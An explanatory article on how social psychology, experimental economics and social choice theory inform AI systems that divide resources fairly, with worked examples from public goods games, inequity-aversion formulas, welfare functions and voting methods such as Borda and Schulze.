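# Cooperative and prosocial AI: using social psychology and social choice to build systems that distribute resources fairly

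## What does it mean for an AI to act prosocially and to distribute resources fairly?

Research on prosocial AI concerns software that works for the benefit of a group and divides money, goods or burdens in ways the members can accept as fair. Most of its tools come from two older fields. Social psychologists and experimental economists study how people cooperate and share when their own money is at stake, and social choice theorists study mathematically how to combine many people's views into one decision. Machines already contribute to decisions about who gets what. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) gives the example of choosing who should receive a kidney transplant.

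Most of the difficulty appears in a small game that four people, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan, play for real money. Ana starts a round with an endowment of 10 coins, and the others start with 4 each. Each player privately pays some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and an AI then divides it among the four. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues used this game to train and test such an AI in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). The AI had to share out the fund "without creating or destroying wealth" and could not touch the coins that players had kept.

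Suppose Ana pays in 5 coins, Ben and Chloe each pay in all 4 of theirs, and Dan pays in 2. The 15 coins become 24. How should the 24 coins be divided among them?

### Five ideas of a fair share

Equal shares would give each player 6 coins. Koster and colleagues call this rule strict egalitarian. It is simple and treats everyone alike, but Dan, who kept half his coins, gets the same share as Ben, who paid in all of his.

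The AI could instead pay people in proportion to their contributions, returning 1.6 coins for every coin paid in. Ana then receives 8, Ben and Chloe 6.4 each, and Dan 3.2. This is the libertarian rule, under which nobody gains from anyone else's payments. But Ana receives the most partly because she started with more coins, which she did nothing to earn.

Under a third idea, which political philosophers call liberal egalitarian, people are responsible for what they do with their means but not for how much they started with. Each player's share therefore depends on the fraction of their endowment they gave up. Ana and Dan each gave half, while Ben and Chloe each gave all, so Ben and Chloe should each receive twice as much as Ana or Dan. Of the 24 coins, Ben and Chloe get 8 each, and Ana and Dan get 4 each.

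Someone who gives priority to the worst-off looks at how much each person would end up with, including the coins they kept, and helps whoever has least. The strict form, maximin, chooses the distribution that leaves the poorest member with as much as possible, while milder prioritarian versions only give the poorest extra weight. In this round the fund is large enough to lift everyone to 7.75 coins, so maximin leads to complete equality. Unlike strict egalitarianism, though, maximin would favour an unequal arrangement if it made the group so productive that even the poorest member gained.

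The last idea is to make the total as large as possible, whoever receives it. This doesn't help the AI choose within a single round, because every way of dividing 24 coins adds up to 24. Over many rounds, it means picking whichever rule draws the most coins into the fund. If all four paid in everything, their 22 coins would become 35.2.

| Rule | Paid out to Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan | Taken home, with kept coins | Gini coefficient | Ana's take-home had she paid in nothing |
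|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 11, 6, 6, 8 | 0.14 | 14 |
| By contribution | 8, 6.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 13, 6.4, 6.4, 5.2 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Relative to means | 4, 8, 8, 4 | 9, 8, 8, 6 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Worst-off first (maximin) | 2.75, 7.75, 7.75, 5.75 | 7.75 each | 0 | 10 |

Researchers usually summarize such outcomes with two numbers, the surplus and the Gini coefficient. The surplus is the total the players take home, which is 31 coins under every rule in the table (24 from the fund and 7 kept back). Koster and colleagues divide this total by the coins the players started with, which gives 31/22, or about 1.41, and lets them compare richer groups with poorer ones. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the sum of the differences between every pair of players, divided by the number of players times the total. Under equal shares, the players hold 11, 6, 6 and 8 coins. The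 six differences are 5, 5, 3, 0, 2 and 2, which add up to 17, so the coefficient is 17 divided by 4 × 31, or about 0.14. Before anyone contributed, it was 0.20. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, it would be 0.38, which Koster and colleagues liken to the inequality of present-day Russia. In a group of four, it would be 0.75 if one person held everything; the maximum comes close to 1 only in large groups.

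Neither the Gini coefficient nor the surplus is enough to judge a distribution alone. Four people with 2 coins each have a Gini coefficient of 0, meaning perfect equality, but very little money, while a large surplus may all belong to one person. Economists therefore combine such concerns in welfare functions, formulas that score a distribution based on how well off each person is under it.

The right-hand column of the table shows how a division that looks fair can give people a reason to contribute less, leaving less to divide later. Under every rule except payment by contribution, Ana would have gained by keeping all her coins, given how the other three played. The fund would then have shrunk from 24 coins to 16.

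### Participant, planner, mediator

An AI could take part in this game in three ways. As a participant, it would take Dan's place and decide how many of its own coins to pay in. Its payoff might be only a score in a program, or real money belonging to a person it plays for.

A planner sets the shares, or in other games decides who deals with whom, but does not take part and has no stake in the result. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Deep mechanism design*. They take the term from economics, where a social planner is whoever sets the rules of exchange for others. Papers in the field often call such a rule a mechanism. Designing one is hard because the planner does not know what people want, and people may have reason to misreport it. An auction is the textbook case. If the highest bidder gets the goods at a price fixed in advance, buyers will exaggerate how much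 they want them. If the winner pays whatever they bid, buyers will bid low. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational buyer has no reason to bid dishonestly.

A mediator might collect the four players' opinions and draft a sharing rule that all of them could accept. It would not play the game itself, and the players would be free to reject its proposal. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that training an AI on votes captures only a thin version of democracy that leaves out deliberation. They hope that language technology will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

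Bonnefon and colleagues instead sort machines by their moral role: agents whose decisions affect people, patients affected by people's decisions, and proxies that act for people. An AI participant can be both an agent and a patient. It is an agent when it decides how much to share and a patient when Ana decides whether to share with it. The division into participant, planner and mediator is more useful for design because it specifies what the system controls and whose money is at risk.

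### Why prosocial and fair are not the same

Prosocial behaviour means acting to benefit others or the group, often with some personal sacrifice, but psychologists disagree on the details. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found that only 70 of 273 journal articles on the subject defined their terms. Some of the definitions they collected require an intention to help, so praying in private for a sick friend counts as prosocial even if it changes nothing. Others require a benefit to someone else, so the prayer does not count, but flattering the boss to win a promotion does, since it pleases the boss. Still others count whatever a society approves of. Altruism is narrower, at least for those who define it by motive, because the other person's good has to be the ultimate goal. A definition by consequences is the easiest to apply to machines, since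 nobody has to establish first whether a program has intentions.

Fairness concerns how shares compare with one another, or with what people have done or need. An AI participant that gave all its coins to Ben and none to Chloe would be generous, but could still be unfair to Chloe. An AI planner that divides other people's money gives up nothing of its own, so it can be fair without being generous. Generosity and fairness can also lead to different actions in the same situation. Someone dividing ten coins with a stranger would give away all ten out of pure altruism, but five out of fairness.

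Players can also end up equal without cooperating at all. If four players start with equal endowments and none of them pays into the fund, they all finish with the same amount, but less than they could have had.

Computer scientists also use "fairness" to describe how a system's mistakes fall on different groups, such as whether a credit-scoring program misjudges women more often than men. Bonnefon and colleagues note that this kind of fairness has many mathematical definitions, which sometimes can't all be satisfied together. A system can make mistakes equally often for every group and still divide money by a rule that most people reject.

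### The games

Most of the evidence in this field comes from economic games, which are short encounters with fixed rules and, usually, real payouts. Their appeal is that being generous in a game costs players money, whereas anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021, *Economic Games*).

In the dictator game, one player receives some coins, for example 10, and decides how many to give to a second player, who has no say. If the first player keeps everything, the second gets nothing, and if they split the coins evenly, each gets 5.

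The ultimatum game adds a veto. If the proposer offers 2 of the 10 coins and the responder accepts, they take home 8 and 2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who counted on that would offer a single coin.

Other games put a whole group into a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines this as a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do. Dawes illustrates it by adapting Garrett Hardin's story of herdsmen who share a pasture. Ten bulls graze there, each weighing 1,000 pounds. If a herdsman with one bull adds an eleventh to the pasture, the grass runs short and every animal weighs only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the herd's total weight has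 fallen from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. Every other herdsman has the same incentive to add a bull. The prisoner's dilemma is the two-person version, in which each person chooses once between cooperating and defecting.

The public goods game is a social dilemma about giving. Four players with 10 coins each can pay into a fund that grows by 60% and is then split equally, so each coin paid in returns only 0.4 coins to the player who paid it. Each player ends with 16 coins if everyone pays in everything, and keeps 10 if nobody pays. But if three pay in everything and one pays nothing, the three get 12 and the fourth gets 22. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who takes a share of what the group produces without contributing. Ana's game is the same except that the players have unequal endowments and the planner decides how to split the fund.

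In a common-pool game, each player is tempted to take too much from a shared resource. For example, suppose a pond holds 100 fish, and the number left after each season's catch grows by a quarter. If four people catch 5 fish each, 80 remain and the stock returns to 100. If they catch 15 each, 40 remain and the stock grows back to only 50, so the same catch next season would empty the pond.

A player's behavior in one game seldom reveals their motive. A proposer who offers half in the ultimatum game may be kind, or may only fear that the other player will refuse. Thielmann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to combine games. If the same player gives nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, fear is the more likely explanation.

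### How the systems learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program observes a situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. For a planner in Ana's game, the situation is what each player holds and has paid in, and the action is a split of the fund. The designers choose the reward according to their idea of a good outcome. If they reward only the surplus, it makes no difference to the program's reward who ends up with the coins. Tacchetti and colleagues describe the AI Economist, a tax planner for a simulated economy. Its designers set the reward to total income multiplied by a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, so that the planner needed both to do well. Trial and error takes far more rounds than researchers could afford to play with paid volunteers. Koster and colleagues therefore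 built virtual players, neural networks (programs with many adjustable numerical settings) that imitate recorded human play, and trained their planner on them, with the virtual players' votes as its reward.

Developers build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training a very large neural network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. They then tune the model further, often by having people compare its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Given a written instruction, such a model can take on any of the three roles: playing dictator with ten coins, recommending how to split a fund, or drafting a compromise. But unless its developers train it specifically for the task, it has no explicit formula for a fair share that researchers could look up, so they have to infer one from its choices. Games are also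 less informative about a model than about a person, because a model that gives away five coins, unlike a person, loses nothing it could have spent.

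## What have experiments shown about how people cooperate and share?

Whoever designs a planner for Ana's game has to predict how the players will react to it. Experiments since the early 1980s have found that people sometimes refuse shares above zero and sometimes pay into a fund that gives them back less than they put in. If they cared only about their own money, they would do neither, and their reactions would be easy to predict. The experiments have also found that people with the same concern for fairness can share evenly under one set of rules and act selfishly under another.

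### Turning down money

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first experiment with the ultimatum game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Pairs of players divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the proposers in 21 pairs offered 37% of the money on average, and seven offered exactly half. When the players returned a week later, the average offer was 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers.

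Thousands of later experiments have produced consistent results. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the money, responders almost always accept such offers, and hardly anyone accepts much less than 20%. Because responders refuse low offers, a proposer who cares only about money would also do best by offering 40 or 50%. The refusals are better evidence of a concern for fairness than the offers, because neither greed nor a wish for the largest total can explain why a responder would turn down 2 coins out of 10.

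### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes enough to pay to avoid them. They called this inequity aversion and wrote it as a formula, which AI researchers later adapted as a training reward:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × [1/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

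- Uᵢ is how good the outcome is for player i, measured in coins.
- xᵢ is what player i takes home, and xⱼ is what another player, j, takes home.
- n is the number of players. The sign Σ means adding up over all the other players, and dividing by n − 1 turns the sum into an average.
- max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) is the amount by which player j is ahead of player i, or zero if j is not ahead. The last term measures i's own lead in the same way.
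- αᵢ, the envy weight, is how much player i minds being behind.
- βᵢ, the guilt weight, is how much player i minds being ahead.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is never larger than α. In a two-player game, a richer player with a β of 0.5 is equally happy to keep a coin or give it to the other player. With a β of 1, that player would throw a coin away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible.

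Suppose a responder with an envy weight (α) of 1 receives an offer of s coins out of 10. The proposer would keep 10 − s and be ahead by 10 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, while refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses any offer below about 3.33 coins. An offer of 3 is worth −1, and an offer of 4 is worth 2. In general, the lowest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α), which is a quarter of the money when α is 0.5 and approaches half as α grows.

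Fehr and Schmidt used the refusals in many experiments to roughly estimate that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1, and 10% have 4. They then checked whether this mix also fitted other games, though they admit the test was crude.

Under this formula, people who dislike inequality equally can still prefer different divisions, which is awkward for a planner. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. For the four divisions of 24 coins worked out earlier, Ana's score is highest under payment by contribution (9.5) and lowest under maximin (7.75). Ben's is highest under maximin (7.75) and lowest under equal shares (3.67), with payment by contribution only slightly better (4). They disagree because the formula counts only the gaps between a person's own take-home and everyone else's, not the gaps between other people.

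Inequity aversion also has little effect where no single person can prevent an unequal result. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in four countries in which nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within five or six rounds, bidding had raised the responder's share to almost the whole sum. Under their formula, even a very fair-minded proposer, who would share about equally in the ordinary ultimatum game, keeps bidding here because the outcome will be unequal anyway and a losing bidder gets nothing.

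### Caring about the total and the worst-off

Suppose Ben now chooses between two outcomes. Either he and Ana get 4 coins each, or he gets 4 and she gets 7.5. Under the formula, with any envy weight above zero, Ben chooses the first, which denies Ana 3.5 coins without benefiting him. Economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin studied simple choices like this in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). Their participants were more willing to give up money to increase what everyone received, especially for those with the least, than to reduce the differences between people.

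Charness and Rabin's formula for this motive is (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × [δ × lowest payoff + (1 − δ) × total payoff]. The weight λ measures how much a person cares about the group compared with themselves, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to the worst-off member. If both of Ben's weights are 0.5, the equal outcome is worth 5 to him and the unequal one about 5.9, so he lets Ana have the extra coins.

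This formula alone cannot explain why anyone rejects an ultimatum offer, because a rejection reduces both the total and the lowest payoff to zero. Charness and Rabin therefore added reciprocity, meaning that people withdraw goodwill from those who have behaved badly. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they left them out of their formula because models with intentions were too hard to apply to larger groups. A planner also cannot infer intentions from a list of final payoffs. The two formulas imply different goals for an AI designer, since a system that only narrows gaps might make the richer person poorer, while one that follows Charness and Rabin's formula would have no reason to.

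### Why contributions fall, and what keeps them up

In repeated public goods games without punishment, players tend to cooperate at first and then contribute less and less. Fehr and Schmidt surveyed 12 such experiments. Contributions averaged 40 to 60% of the endowment in the early rounds, but in the last round 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

One explanation is that the players were always selfish and needed time to understand the game. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found evidence for a different one. They gave 44 students at the University of Zurich 20 tokens each and had them play in groups of four, with the same return of 0.4 per token as in the earlier example. Besides making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from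 0 to 20 tokens. A die then picked one member of each group, whose table determined their actual contribution. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. Thirteen chose to contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. Six raised their contributions along with the others' up to about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and three fitted none of these patterns. Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others, and only about 12% of their planned contributions were above the others' average.

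This mix of people is enough to produce the decline, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three group members each contribute what the other members contributed on average in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start with 10 tokens each, they contribute about 6.7 each in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3 in the fourth. Fischbacher and colleagues call their explanation of the decline tentative because it assumes that people's tables don't change with experience. When they asked the students to fill in the table again after the experiment, the answers were nearly identical, but no money depended on that second table.

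In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether punishment could stop the decline. Their 112 students played ten rounds of the same game without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied among students. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had paid in and could then assign points to one another. Each point cut the recipient's income for that round by 10% and also cost the sender something.

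Suppose three members each contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The three now have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. If each of the three spends 2 tokens to assign the free rider two punishment points, the free rider loses 60% and is left with 17.6, while the three keep 22 each. If the free rider had also contributed everything, all four would have had 32. But punishing is also a kind of contribution, because the punisher pays for it and everyone benefits if the free rider reforms, so selfish players would never punish in a single encounter.

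Fehr and Gächter's students did it often, and contributions rose. The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In one of the ten groups that stayed together, all four members paid in nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Punishment was less effective in two others, which ended at only 13.5 and 10.5 tokens, and groups with changing partners never settled on a common standard. Students punished someone more heavily the further that person's contribution fell below the average of the others. They reported anger at free riders, which may explain why they paid to punish people they were very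 unlikely to meet again.

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, one person can determine whether a group cooperates. In this four-player game without punishment, if the players know that one member has a guilt weight below 0.6, the only stable outcome is that nobody contributes. With punishment, one member who dislikes inequality strongly enough can credibly threaten to punish people who don't contribute, which gives everyone else a reason to contribute. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because a group in which nobody contributes can also be stable.

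### Communities that manage what they share

Real herdsmen often meet to agree on rules and watch one another's animals, unlike the herdsmen in the story that Dawes adapted. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined long-lasting arrangements for shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter.

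Ostrom found that successful communities tended to have several features in common. They had decided who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions and could be changed with input from users. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and people had cheap ways to resolve disputes. Case studies like these cannot show how much each feature contributed, which is one reason Ostrom also ran experiments.

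Fehr and Gächter describe a 1992 experiment by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner in which participants played a repeated common-pool game. They could punish one another at a cost to themselves and, in some conditions, talk face to face. The groups stayed together, did not know when the game would end, and could track each member's record, so punishing someone early could benefit the punisher later. Fehr and Gächter removed these incentives to find out whether people would punish anyway. Ostrom's version is the better model of a village, where people keep the same neighbors. Talking can also encourage cooperation without punishment. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which players who could make unenforceable promises came close to full cooperation.

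### Effort, luck and the society people come from

In most ultimatum experiments, the money comes from the experimenter, and neither player has done anything to deserve more of it. Güth and Kocher describe what happens when players buy or earn their roles. In one series of experiments, participants bid for the roles in an auction. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders and then offered about a third of the money, and hardly anyone split it equally. Equal splits also became less common when the players with better quiz scores became proposers.

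The economist Alexander Cappelen and colleagues separated effort from luck more directly in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007). Participants chose how much to invest, earned a return at a rate the researchers had assigned at random, and then divided the joint proceeds with another participant. Some participants followed a strict egalitarian ideal, some a libertarian one, and some a liberal egalitarian one, which in this setting meant rewarding the investment but not the rate of return. Cappelen and others later asked Americans and Norwegians to redistribute earnings between workers as spectators. People in both countries accepted inequality more readily when it reflected performance than when it reflected luck, but Americans accepted more of it overall.

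Differences between societies can be much larger than that. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and found average offers from 26 to 58%. Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, link such variation in how people treat strangers to markets, religion and community structure. These associations do not establish that markets make people fairer. The rules of a game can also hide differences in attitudes. In the four-country experiment, responders in the United States and Slovenia rejected more ultimatum offers than those in Japan and Israel, yet competitive bidding produced the same lopsided outcome in all four countries.

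Punishment also varies between places, and people sometimes punish those who cooperate. In Zurich, some students punished people who had paid in more than average, though free riders received much harsher punishment. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for a 2008 study, they found far more of this antisocial punishment in some places, including Athens and Muscat. Where it was common, the option to punish did little or nothing to increase cooperation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) reports that leaving some possible strategies out of simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma led to overestimates of cooperation. Someone designing a planner could make the same mistake by using virtual players that never punish generous people.

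### How far the results carry

Fehr and Schmidt report that the usual pattern of ultimatum offers held in Indonesia when the sum to be divided equaled about three months' income. The most common objection to these experiments, that the stakes are small, is therefore fairly weak, at least for ultimatum offers.

The choice of participants is a more serious problem. Fischbacher and colleagues studied 44 students and Fehr and Gächter studied 112, none of them studying economics, so their exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Online experiments reach people far from any campus, but those people still choose to sign up and usually play with strangers for small amounts. Fehr and Wu report that studies of the broader population also find that purely self-interested people are a minority. That supports the claim that many people care about fairness, but not any particular value of α or β.

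Fehr and Wu's main concern is that laboratory games leave out much of what shapes people's sense of fairness elsewhere. In the laboratory, participants compare themselves with the other players, and Fehr and Schmidt could plausibly treat an equal split as fair because participants arrived as equals and got their roles by chance. An employee may compare her pay with her teammates' pay, the pay of others in her occupation, or her own salary last year. Unequal raises within a firm make the workers who lose out more likely to quit, and people consider inequality among their coworkers more unfair than inequality in society as a whole. A contract or a past promise can also change what people feel they are owed.

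Experiments with groups of four also provide little evidence about incomes across a whole country. In one experiment that Fehr and Wu cite, participants redistributing income across many ranks paid most attention to the poorest, the richest and those just above or below themselves. If people generally judge this way, the Gini coefficient, which includes the gaps between all incomes, may not reliably predict which income distributions they will accept.

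People also care about how a decision is made. They may accept a bad result if they could speak, the rules were consistent and someone explained the decision, though Fehr and Wu say that researchers do not yet know when an outcome becomes too harsh for fair procedures to help. Someone may favor rewarding merit as a spectator, then reject the same rule when it costs them money. That person may have changed their idea of fairness or may be giving it less weight, and most existing experiments cannot distinguish the two.

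### Hypotheses for designers

Nearly all of these experiments involved people dealing with other people, and people may respond differently to a machine. For an AI that divides resources, the findings therefore suggest design requirements that researchers still have to test:

- Contributions will last longer if the system makes sure that free riders do not end up better off than contributors, and if members can see that others are paying their share.
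- People will accept unequal shares more readily if the system distinguishes what they did from what they happened to start with.
- A system that raises the total and protects the worst-off will win more support than one that only narrows gaps.
- Penalties will work better if they start small and if the group can change them. The designer should first check whether people in that community also punish those who contribute the most.
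- Fairness weights estimated in one population will predict poorly in another, so designers will need to measure them again among the people affected, including whom those people compare themselves with.
- The same division will meet less resistance if people had a say in the rule and received an explanation of the result.

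## How can social choice theory turn different views of fairness into one decision?

Cappelen and colleagues found that people who all care about fairness may still disagree about which division is fair, but a planner has to choose one. Social choice theory treats this as two separate tasks, depending on what the planner knows. If the planner can measure each person's gains and compare them across people, it can score every possible division with a welfare function and choose the one with the highest score. Often, though, the planner has only rankings, such as Ana's stated preference for one division over another, and has to combine them as in an election.

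### When gains can be compared

Suppose a planner has 12 hours of tutoring to divide between two pupils, A and B. Each hour raises A's test score by 3 points and B's by 1.

The utilitarian welfare function adds up the gains. Moving an hour from B to A always raises the total by 2 points, so A gets all 12 hours. Maximin makes the smaller gain as large as possible, which gives A 3 hours and B 9 hours, so that both pupils gain 9 points. The Nash welfare function, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the gains. The product is highest when each pupil gets six hours (18 × 6 = 108), and moving an hour in either direction lowers it to 105.

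| Welfare function | What it scores | Hours for A and B | Gains of A and B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum | 12, 0 | 36, 0 | 36 |
| Nash | Product | 6, 6 | 18, 6 | 24 |
| Maximin | Smallest gain | 3, 9 | 9, 9 | 18 |

Under the Nash function, a small transfer is worth making if it raises the recipient's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the giver's. The function therefore favours broad benefits. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The utilitarian scores are equal, but the Nash function ranks the first option higher (for two people, 2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3).

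The utilitarian and maximin divisions depend on how the planner measures gains. If B's test had four times as many points, each hour would bring B 4 points instead of 1. The utilitarian planner would then give every hour to B, and the maximin planner would give A nearly 7 hours instead of 3. The Nash division would still be 6 hours each, because multiplying all of B's gains by the same number doesn't change which division has the largest product of gains.

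### Dividing without envy

A division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own, so checking for envy-freeness doesn't require comparing different people's gains. In the tutoring example, maximin gives both pupils the same gain but leaves A envious, because B's 9 hours would have brought A 27 points rather than 9. The even split leaves neither pupil envious.

Envy-freeness can be impossible when a good cannot be split. If two patients need the same donated kidney, whoever goes without it will envy the other, and the only way to prevent envy is to give it to neither. Researchers often use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one person to envy another's share as long as the envy would disappear if a single item were removed from that share. Giving the kidney to either patient meets this standard, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

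The weaker standard is more useful when there are several items. Suppose Ana and Ben take turns choosing among three items that both value at 6, 3 and 2 coins. Ana goes first and gets items worth 8 coins, while Ben gets 3. Ben envies her, but he wouldn't if her first pick were removed, because she would have only 2. Taking turns always meets the weaker standard if the value of a share is the sum of its items, because Ben makes each of his picks before Ana's next one and so values his at least as much.

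### Which compromise people choose

Some decisions involve choosing one option for several people rather than dividing something among them. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked American online participants to choose one drink for two hotel guests, using points that showed how much each guest enjoyed each drink. In one of the 20 rounds, the four drinks gave the guests 3 and 4 points, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12. The first drink is the most equal, the second is best for the less happy guest, the third has the highest total, and the fourth gives one guest the most points.

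Most choices followed maximin. Gates and colleagues measured, in standard errors, how far participants' choices exceeded random ones on each criterion. When the participant played the hotel manager, maximin scored 19.7, the total 11.2 and equality 10.9. The order was the same when a robot was the manager and participants said what it should serve (16.7, 10.7 and 8.6). Whether the guests were friends or strangers made little difference. In later experiments with two or three drinks in a row, participants favoured the guest who was worse off over the whole series.

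The exception came when participants were told that they were one of the guests, but not which one. This is a version of the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it. Here the total scored slightly higher (8.7 against 7.8) than maximin, the criterion Rawls argued for, and equality did no better than chance. When Gates and colleagues treated all the choices behind the veil as one person's, they estimated that this person gave maximin a weight of 0.52 and the total a weight of 0.48.

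These results fit Charness and Rabin's finding that people care about both the total and the worst-off. But each condition had only about 35 participants, and neither guest had worked harder or needed the drink more. The task also assumed that 5 points of enjoyment meant the same for both guests, which is what a real planner would find hardest to establish.

### When majorities go round in circles

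If the planner cannot compare gains, it can still ask people to rank the options. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each wants as many coins as possible.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Y | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 45 | 55 |

Ana and Chloe both get more under X than under Y, so X beats Y. Ben and Chloe prefer Z to X, so Z beats X. But Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, so Y beats Z. The majority votes form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group first votes on Y and Z and then compares the winner with X, X wins, but if it starts with X and Y, Z wins.

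Adding a fairer option doesn't help. For any division of the coins, someone can propose taking one person's share and splitting it between the other two, who will both vote for it. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0). Voters who dislike inequality may resist such proposals, but only if the dislike is strong. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Ana would prefer an equal split to (50, 50, 0) only if her guilt weight were above two-thirds.

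### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings fully avoids such trouble. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

- The method must work whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking must be complete and consistent. If the group prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must also prefer X to Z.
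- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too.
- The group's preference between X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

With three or more options, the only methods that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always shares one particular person's preferences. Majority voting meets all four when there are only two options, but with three or more it fails the second condition, as the coin example shows. Koster and colleagues had players vote on sharing rules two at a time, but such votes can still form a cycle when there are more than two rules.

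Arrow's theorem applies to rankings. Adding up comparable gains produces a consistent order without a dictator because the gains measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that when only rankings are available, the usual way to avoid Arrow's result is to give up the fourth condition.

### The Borda and Schulze methods

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. The letters could stand for three sharing rules.

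| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Here too the majorities form a cycle. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8.

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third place. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. An option's score equals the number of times voters rank it above another option. The method therefore rewards options that many people find reasonably acceptable, even if few put them first.

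The Schulze method, which an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine uses to choose among draft statements, compares chains of majority wins. A chain is as strong as its weakest win. A beats B with 12 votes. B beats C with 13 votes and C beats A with 15, so the chain from B to A has a strength of 13. Because 13 is more than 12, B ranks above A. In the same way, B ranks above C (13 against 12) and C above A (15 against 12), so B wins. Under instant runoff, a third common method, C drops out because it has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B.

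So the same ballots produce a different winner under each of the three methods. The example also shows how the methods break Arrow's fourth condition. If A withdrew, B would beat C under Borda by 13 points to 10, although nobody had changed their mind about B or C. If C withdrew, A would beat B under Schulze. Conitzer and colleagues do not argue that one method is right for every purpose, so a developer who picks one is also judging what counts as a fair compromise.

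### Misreporting preferences

Voters can sometimes get a better result by lying. The nine voters who rank B, C, A get their second choice, C, under Borda. If two of them rank C last instead, C falls to 23 points and B wins with 24. But if all nine do so, A, their last choice, wins with 29. The Schulze method has the same problem. If the two voters whose true ranking is C, B, A swap B and A on their ballots, A's win over B grows to 14 votes and C wins instead of B.

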